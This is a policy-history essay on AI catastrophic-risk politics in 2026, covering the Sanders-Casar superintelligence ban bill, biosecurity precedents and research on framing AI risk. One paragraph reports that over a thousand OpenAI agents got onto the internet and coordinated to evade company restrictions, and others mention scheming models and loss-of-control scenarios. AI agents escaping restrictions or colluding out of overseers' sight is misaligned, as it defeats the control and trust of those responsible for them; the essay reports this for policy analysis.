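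In April 2026 Anthropic was so worried about the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview that it released it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* questions whether such firms deserved that trust. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in finding them. A company that delays its own product gives officials better evidence of danger than one that signs a letter, because the company gives something up by delaying. But the alarm was partly temporary, and by June Anthropic was selling a model of the same class with added safeguards.

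Incidents followed over the summer. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cited one that had come to light in July when they announced their plan for a ban. The press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sponsors promoting a bill naturally pick the most frightening details, but they could now cite actual events, while the campaigners of 2023 had only forecasts.

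### September 2026

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Five days after the announcement, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, said publicly that he had left Anthropic. He had been there only four months and gave up his shares so that he could speak. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His resignation became public too late to have prompted the bill, but it probably explains much of the attention the bill then received.

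His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The publicity grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The worry was not new, and researchers had given similar estimates in surveys for years, often to express deep uncertainty. But most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing.

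Coxon played much the same role as Hinton had in 2023, that of a problem broker who left a company and gave something up. He was far less eminent, and The Daily Wire, in *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria*, criticized news coverage for leaving out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. That criticism is reasonable but does not apply to Hubinger, who was senior and still employed there. Other critics thought Hubinger's post was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from going public.

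Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Yet Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that lawmakers had only "concepts of a plan". The House had four more working days before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to use them for a data centre bill. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that extreme predictions usually damaged their makers' credibility.

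On 15 September the Future of Life Institute put Sanders and Bannon on the same stage in Washington at its Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced development. Bannon attacked the technology companies just as hard, but he wanted to cut China off from American chips and know-how before turning to rules at home. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the speakers agreed that safeguards should be stronger but not on what they should be. Sanders's and Bannon's proposals on China were close to opposites, because a country cut off from American technology has little reason to sign a treaty.

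### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The two sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, gives a definition in two parts. An AI system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of them:

- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
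- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The word "match" matters a great deal because most writers use "artificial general intelligence" for AI that merely equals human ability. On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. A strict reader of the summary could conclude that the bill would ban a model already on sale.

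The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to release advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

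Del Schlangen made the sharpest criticism of the bill's text in the libertarian magazine Reason in November. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors had said that existing models could automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

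A supporter could answer that this is intentional, since a ban that begins only once superintelligence exists would come too late. That defends acting on early signs, but it does not help a company's lawyers work out which systems are legal, and prison sentences make the vagueness more serious. Some employees of the companies were willing to accept that vagueness. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

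### Were solutions ready?

Congress had more solutions to hand in September 2026 than it had had in 2023. Several proposals existed before Coxon's post.

| Proposal | Backers | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Submit the largest models to a federal evaluation programme |
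| "Kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Build in a shutdown that a person can trigger |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Nothing compulsory; a standards agency would write guidelines for AI agents |
| Select committee on AI | Senator Ruben Gallego and Lieu (Democrats) | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (Independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Stop advanced development and seek approval later |

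The senators' 2025 bill defined superintelligence more narrowly than the Sanders-Casar summary. Its definition combined long periods of autonomous operation, human-level or better thinking in most fields, and a potential to change itself to escape control, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains. The bill also used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and, according to CongressDocket, counted "scheming behavior" by a model as a reportable incident. Nine months after its introduction, it had not had a floor debate. Common Dreams reports that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their voluntary scheme on the same day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, so legislators had something close to both the mildest and the harshest options.

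These proposals were ready on paper, but Congress had done little of the slow preparation Kingdon called softening up. Members had spent years hearing about deepfakes, jobs and China, and almost none hearing about prison terms for training a model. The backers also didn't agree on one text, which is Kingdon's fifth reason for a window closing. Even Moran, who co-sponsored the kill switch proposal, warned that "we need AI to flourish". Others, including Wimbish and Dayen (2026) in the left-leaning magazine article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued that the government could use existing laws. Wimbish and Dayen also suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown for financial reasons.

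The alarm looked much like that of 2023. When Sam Hammond wrote that year that AI "presents an enormous threat", Washington had just become worried about AI, the White House was questioning chief executives, and Congress was hurrying to find ways to regulate. In both years, insiders raised the alarm, the argument was old but new to most of the public, and no mass-casualty accident had occurred.

In 2023 Sunak and Biden each wanted to act and could do so without much legislation. In 2026 Trump was rejecting calls for oversight, even from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the campaigners' main proposal needed his signature. Voters had also turned against AI for other reasons. Cappelletti reports that 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about its effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. That discontent gave politicians a reason to be tough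 on AI companies, but it could just as easily lead to rules about data centres, which were the subject of the House Republicans' bill.

The measures that did get through in September were again modest and did not restrict AI development. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years before, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

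### After the midterms

Investors began to worry that the Democrats' victory in the November elections would slow data centre construction (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Many Democrats had already said in September that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they took control. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, found that progressives also wanted the party's presidential hopefuls to take up the issue.

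Casar then narrowed his focus to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI. In early November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI". A few days later he told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republicans.

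This fits Kingdon's concept of coupling. An indicator had changed, and Casar attached to it the part of his proposal that seemed easiest to pass. Wiener did something similar between SB 1047 and SB 53, but Casar did it within weeks instead of a year. The weak point is the definition of "recursive self-improvement", a term the September bill uses once and doesn't explain. Companies already use AI for much of their research, so a skinny bill would have to distinguish ordinary automation from the kind Casar fears.

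In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). His bill had not become law. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Any new version will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

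## Comparison with biosecurity: expert warnings and frightening events

Several of the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected governments to act on catastrophic AI risk only after a disaster. Biosecurity, the effort to prevent accidents and attacks with dangerous organisms, is a good test of that expectation. As with AI, the warnings came from a few experts, disasters were rare, and people argued largely from scenarios. Of four American campaigns since the 1970s, two led to government rules before any accident or attack.

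### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genetic material from two sources, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a colleague might accidentally create a deadly microbe. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, Berg, Maxine Singer, David Baltimore and others brought leading biologists and some lawyers to the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers held their own meeting in 2017. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) advised that most of the work should go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the meeting with the guidelines issued in 1976 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main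 American funder of biomedical research.

There was no focusing event, since nobody had fallen ill. A new technique had alarmed the people who used it, and they had good reasons to regulate themselves. They wanted to resume their experiments, and safety rules let them do so. Most of them also depended on NIH, which had set up an advisory committee on the subject four months before the meeting and could make its guidelines a condition of funding. Some historians think the participants treated the matter too narrowly, as a technical question of risk. The technique also had commercial potential. Stanford was seeking a patent on it during the same period, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976.

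The guidelines have lasted much longer than the alarm. Fifty years later, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. The new policy would apply to every experiment at an institution that receives NIH funding, including experiments funded by others. Institutions without NIH funding would still not have to follow it, and NIH asked the public how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

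### A novel, a bag of sugar and the anthrax letters

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who argued that terrorists would turn to germs, was a classic issue entrepreneur in the campaign of the 1990s. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, used government documents, memoirs and interviews with nine participants to trace how Lederberg and his allies won over the Clinton administration. She openly criticizes the campaign but sets out the arguments of both sides.

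The event that helped Lederberg most was a chemical attack in Japan. In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people. Lederberg and Frank Young, a senior health official, said that terrorists had crossed a threshold, but Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, thought the attack showed how difficult such weapons were to make and spread. Milton Leitenberg, who studied biological warfare, later found that the cult's earlier attempts to use anthrax had failed even though it had money and some trained staff. The Japanese government treated the subway attack as a crime, improved video surveillance and did not outlaw the cult. In Washington, advocates used the attack to argue for a national biodefence programme. This contrast supports Birkland's view that the effect of a shocking event depends on whether an organised group is ready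 to use it.

The historical record favoured the sceptics. Wright cites a study of 269 claimed uses of biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century. Only 27 were substantiated cases of a terrorist group even expressing interest in such agents. Five of these involved use or attempted use, and only one harmed people. In that case, a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, but nobody died.

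Vivid stories had more effect than these figures. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. That month Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a scientist infects New York with an engineered virus. Richard Danzig, a former Pentagon official, had helped Preston gain access to government officials, and Young had advised him. President Clinton read the novel on the recommendation of Craig Venter, a gene-sequencing entrepreneur, and began asking officials whether the plot was plausible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dates the administration's biodefence drive from when the book joined the president's reading list. Wright's account suggests that the novel sped up a policy that others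 had already prepared, since Lederberg and two Pentagon panels were arguing for it before Clinton read the book.

Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism, still thought most departments were not taking the threat seriously. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told him to scare the cabinet. In March 1998 Clarke ran a secret exercise in which an invented hybrid virus spread through California, and cabinet members found they had little idea what to do. The exercise did not address whether anybody could make such a virus. On 10 April seven experts briefed the president, including Lederberg, Young and Venter, who had helped choose the group. They asked for almost $2 billion over five years.

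Clinton announced three directives on 22 May, one of which made Clarke the national coordinator for counterterrorism. The health department's budget for countering bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999, and Congress gave the department $278 million for 2000, more than the White House had requested.

Paul Pillar, then deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought this fear-driven spending drew money and attention away from likelier attacks, and he recalled that emergency exercises always seemed to involve chemical or biological weapons. In 2001 al-Qaeda used hijacked airliners instead. Wright also found that six of the seven experts later benefited as members of, or advisers to, biotechnology companies with biodefence contracts. The publicity may even have given terrorists ideas. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote of biological and chemical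 weapons in an April 1999 letter that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention".

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people. In 1999 Bruce Hoffman, another RAND specialist, had warned that a small, carefully planned attack could cause fear out of all proportion to its casualties, and the letters did so. President George W. Bush asked Congress to fund Project BioShield, a programme to develop drugs and vaccines against biological attack, and Congress almost unanimously set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. Ivins was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so if the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the kind of programme that Congress expanded in response.

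Lederberg's side was partly right, however. Officials used a national stockpile of the kind that the seven experts had requested to send antibiotics to people exposed to the letters. Wright shows convincingly that the experts overstated how likely a mass attack was and how easily terrorists could carry one out, but that does not make the preparations worthless.

### Bird flu and the rules on dangerous research

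In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a laboratory version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers on the virus halted their work voluntarily and decided for themselves to resume in early 2013, shortly before the US government published new rules.

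Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and other outside critics formed the Cambridge Working Group in July 2014. They wanted scientists to stop creating new strains that might cause a pandemic until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits. That summer American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these lapses is known to have made anyone ill, but they were enough to help a group with a specific request. In October the White House paused new funding for some of the experiments.

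| Date | What had happened | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2013 | Bird flu experiments | Required reviews of research that could also help a weapon maker |
| October 2014 | Laboratory lapses | Paused new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Three years of review | Ended the pause and began screening proposals |
| May 2024 | COVID-19 | Extended special reviews to more experiments |
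| May 2025 | Donald Trump's return to office | Suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | No new event | Banned federal funding for it |

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the 2024 rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. Trump signed his order a day before those rules were due to take effect. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government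 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

These rules outlasted public attention because each government altered the review system it inherited. Researchers still classify their own work, their institutions check it, and federal officials decide whether to fund it. But the people who first campaigned for the rules had little control over the later versions. Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), and cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He thought the 2026 policy was so loosely worded that agencies could make it either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

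Microbiologists objected more strongly. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) predicts that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, one of the society's officers said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that work NIH had paused in June 2025 was to stay suspended until agencies finished their guidance. A rule can therefore last in a form its first supporters would not have chosen.

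### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Known life uses only one form of each, such as "right-handed" DNA. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might all fail to stop it.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that a mirror organism could pose an extraordinary threat. Two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies signed. According to Think Global Health, some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology, and they thought it was still 10 to 30 years away. Scientists first raised the danger in 1992, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, and the European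 Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects since, some as recently as 2019.

Official bodies took up the warning quickly. WHO (2026) published questions and answers about mirror life in February, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to build it was growing. The advisers, as quoted by the United Nations University, considered the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror cells "extraordinarily high". The RAND Forecasting Initiative had asked forecasters whether the American, EU or British government would put mirror biology under dual-use oversight by the end of 2030. In July 2026 the American government used a footnote to add the creation of mirror organisms to the research it bans.

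No accident or attack prompted that decision. The scientists succeeded partly because the ban required almost no sacrifice. Ireland knew of no group still trying to build a mirror organism, and the signatories were giving up their own project. They were also lucky that the dispute over COVID-19 and Wuhan had already led the White House to write a policy on dangerous biology, so adding mirror life took only a line. The 2014 critics had used laboratory lapses in much the same way. Kingdon would call both cases coupling, though the political opportunity for mirror life came from a different problem.

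Harder choices remain because mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but some of the research that produces them could also help somebody build a mirror cell. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks. Officials are still learning the subject. In November, RAND published Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), offering it as a common factual basis for people who might come across the idea in a briefing.

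### What AI campaigners took from biosecurity

Biosecurity and AI risk share funders and staff. Open Philanthropy's grants and Horizon's fellowships covered both. Danzig, who had helped Preston with his novel, wrote a report in 2018 on how armed forces might lose control of new technologies, including AI. Jason Matheny worked at a biosecurity centre before he founded CSET and ran RAND.

Warnings about biological attacks and about AI also share a way of reasoning. Wright contrasts people who asked what an attacker could conceivably do with people who asked what attackers had done. Lederberg asked the first question, as do most people who warn about AI. Jenkins warned that this method can produce a "fact-free scaffold of anxieties", because vulnerabilities are endless and the worst case soon looks like a forecast. His warning applies to AI, but past attacks are a poor guide when the tools are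 changing fast. Lederberg made the same argument about genetic engineering, and the mass attack he feared has not happened in the three decades since.

AI campaigners could point to biological weapons as a danger that officials already understood. By 2023 the American government had spent twenty-five years setting up offices, stockpiles and exercises to prepare for a biological attack. Some officials were therefore already responsible for dealing with a warning that a chatbot might help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody had that responsibility for warnings about machines that seek power. Biden's order included measures on screening synthetic DNA, and both California's vetoed bill and Britain's renamed institute covered biological weapons. Even the Trump administration, despite its hostility to warnings about AI, told its science office in July 2026 to convene a group on AI and biology.

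The strength of the biological argument depends on what stops would-be attackers. If Leitenberg was right that Aum Shinrikyo failed at production and dispersal, written advice may help little, because those are practical skills. If a group mainly lacks someone to plan the work and diagnose failed experiments, a capable model could supply much of what the cult was missing. The July policy leaves part of this risk unaddressed, since it generally allows federally funded scientists to design new biological agents on a computer and its restrictions begin only when a proposal includes plans to make or modify one. Even if campaigners succeed with the biological argument, a government can act on pathogens and still do nothing about loss of control.

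### Treaties, attacks and grants

Biosecurity campaigners started with a treaty, which AI campaigners lack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of such weapons, so Lederberg never had to persuade anyone that using disease as a weapon was wrong. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, hid a huge weapons programme in supposedly civilian laboratories. Most of the seven experts who met Clinton wanted research money, which was easier to grant, and only Barbara Rosenberg urged him to strengthen the treaty. Wright records that over the next two years the United States worked to weaken proposals for inspections.

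Both sides of the biosecurity debate could also cite real attacks. Campaigners could point to the Tokyo attack and later the anthrax letters, while sceptics could point out how few people these killed. Neither side of the AI debate has a record of mass casualties to cite.

Biosecurity and AI differ most in who pays for the research. NIH could enforce the Asilomar guidelines, and the White House could pause flu experiments in 2014, because the government funded so much of the work. Even in biology, this funding gives the government little control over private laboratories, and the July policy acknowledges that stopping their dangerous research would take a new statute. Private firms make almost all the notable AI models, so a president who wanted to pause frontier AI would have few grants to withhold and would probably need Congress to pass a law.

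## How the danger was framed, and what experiments show

People who warned about AI catastrophe had no victims to point to, so a lot depended on how they framed, or presented, the danger. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford (1988), in *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization*, divided framing into three tasks. The first is to diagnose the problem, including who or what is to blame. For example, parents worried about speeding outside a school can blame careless drivers or a road so wide and straight that it encourages speeding. The second is to propose a remedy, which follows from the diagnosis. Parents who blame drivers will want fines, and those who blame the road will want speed humps. The third is to give people a reason to act themselves, such as the thought that the next child hit could be theirs.

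Campaigners can do one of these tasks well and neglect another. The 2023 extinction statement, for example, contained a frightening diagnosis and no remedy.

### Bodily harm and short causal chains

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns across borders did best on issues of legal equality and of bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially harm that a short, clear causal chain links to whoever is responsible. Activists against the marketing of infant formula in poor countries, for example, held the manufacturers responsible for babies' deaths, although dirty water and poverty also played a part.

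AI catastrophe fits this description badly. The bodily harm would be enormous, but nobody has suffered it yet, and if everybody is a potential victim, no group stands out as vulnerable. The misuse version has a fairly short causal chain, in which a terrorist gets help from a chatbot and people die of the resulting disease, but the obvious culprit is the terrorist.

The causal chain for loss of control is much longer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes a version in which the system seeks power and improves itself until it can outwit anyone who tries to correct it. A campaigner has to explain every step, and nobody in the story intends harm.

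The deaths of two American teenagers fit Keck and Sikkink's description much better. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. Critics could explain what they thought had gone wrong by referring only to a child, a product and the company that sold it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose a little when the 2023 statement came out and hardly moved during the Bletchley summit. In August 2025, press coverage of Raine's death produced a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time after years near zero. Searches reflect curiosity, which may not last or lead to action, but the pattern is what Keck and Sikkink would have predicted.

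### Five ways to describe the danger

Campaigners, officials and companies have used at least five frames for the dangers of AI.

| Frame | Diagnosis | Usual remedy | Audience it suited | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, on a par with nuclear war | A technology could kill everyone | Make it a global priority | Heads of government, scientists, company heads | Who is responsible, and present harms |
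| National security | Enemies could use AI for weapons and hacking | Government testing, export controls | Defence officials, many conservatives | Disasters without an enemy |
| Loss of human control | Developers cannot reliably steer what they build | A pause, a ban or an off switch | AI safety researchers | Any present victim |
| Company recklessness | Firms race for profit and others bear the risk | Liability, audits, penalties | Voters on left and right who distrust big technology firms | Rival states, and accidents at careful firms |
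| Harm to children and jobs | Products already hurt families and workers | Age limits, liability, labour policy | Parents, workers, most voters | Catastrophe |

The extinction frame spread quickly among officials. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning almost word for word to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite her speech as evidence that the idea was already shaping policy. They also point to SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. The bill referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

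They are less convincing when they say that Elon Musk's ties to Donald Trump, and other technology investors' ties to JD Vance, moved the extinction agenda to the centre of American policy. Trump's revocation of Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris suggest the opposite.

The national security frame suited ministries that already dealt with weapons and hacking, and Britain's renamed institute adopted it. But opponents of regulation could use it just as easily. In 2024, lobbyists invoked China to argue that the dangers of AI were a reason to build it faster.

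Some researchers object that all the popular stories about AI make its future look already decided. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group concerned that AI could cause human extinction, warned that superintelligence would destroy humanity and wanted governments to be able to shut down AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen presented technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as an enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute wanted marginalised communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

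Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such narratives leave officials with fewer options. This seems true of Andreessen but less so of the other two, since both thought that people could stop or reject the technology. The study also uses only one text to represent each group.

The extinction frame has a further weakness outside rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction should be treated as the most important risk of AI, and asks whose livelihood is at stake in that fear. Its example is online misinformation in Kenya, which did damage before modern chatbots existed.

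Blaming reckless companies appeals to the widest political range, which helps explain how Sanders and Bannon could share a stage. In *UK AI Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults in June 2026, people were wary of letting a few Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future. Voters leaving the governing Labour Party were the most worried about AI. Of these voters, those who had given up on the political system were moving to Reform UK, on the right, while those who thought it could be repaired were moving to the Greens.

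### Stories sent to state legislators

A story can get a legislator's attention as well as expert information can, according to a field experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six emails. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and control emails gave only basic background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

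The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, their paper on the experiment, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and stories by 34 per cent. They treat the two as equally effective. Legislators responded as much to ethics as to economics, regardless of party.

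One of the stories concerned rivalry between the United States and China. Another, as Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. His case has an identifiable victim and a short causal chain. But none of the emails was about extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether such a message would have worked. Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators will vote. For campaigners choosing whom to approach, the most useful result may be that offices in states with little experience of AI legislation engaged more. Offices in well-staffed legislatures also engaged more, although poorly staffed ones probably need outside information most.

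### Messages for the public

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make the public act. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people on the risks of AI. In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate everything as important.

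Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest people. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and extinction did worst overall. Extinction ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth of six.

The researchers suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI messages. Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did affect public opinion. They reply that many viewers at the time could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War, and that nobody has such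 memories of an AI takeover.

The test is a limited guide to campaigning because it ranks messages against one another but does not show that any of them would get people to act. It used only three messages per theme, so one badly received message could lower a whole theme's result, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The focus groups also gave reason for caution about the winning theme, because people worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and did not connect the problem with politics.

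British evidence is similar on extinction but not on jobs. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, describes plans for message experiments. In March 2026 the group ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as opinions.

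The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 60 per cent worried about what AI would do to relationships, and 57 per cent about what it would do to jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31 per cent of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on low incomes worried more than others, and the researchers think many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them.

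Poll results on extinction depend heavily on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without giving them a list. Nine per cent named AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Far more people say they are concerned when the pollster names the danger. In several polls on loss of control, about 60 per cent said so, close to the figure in the 2026 *Politico* poll that Forlini cited. These results do not show that fear rose steeply, because a person who has never thought about AI and extinction can still call the risk moderate when asked.

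*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people saw preventing human extinction in general as a priority and wanted society to spend much more on it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought the chance would have to be higher for prevention to be the top priority. So an average person may accept a warning about AI and still think other problems are more pressing.

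### The distraction argument

Critics of the extinction frame often argue that it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A House of Lords committee later gave a similar warning about distracting policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

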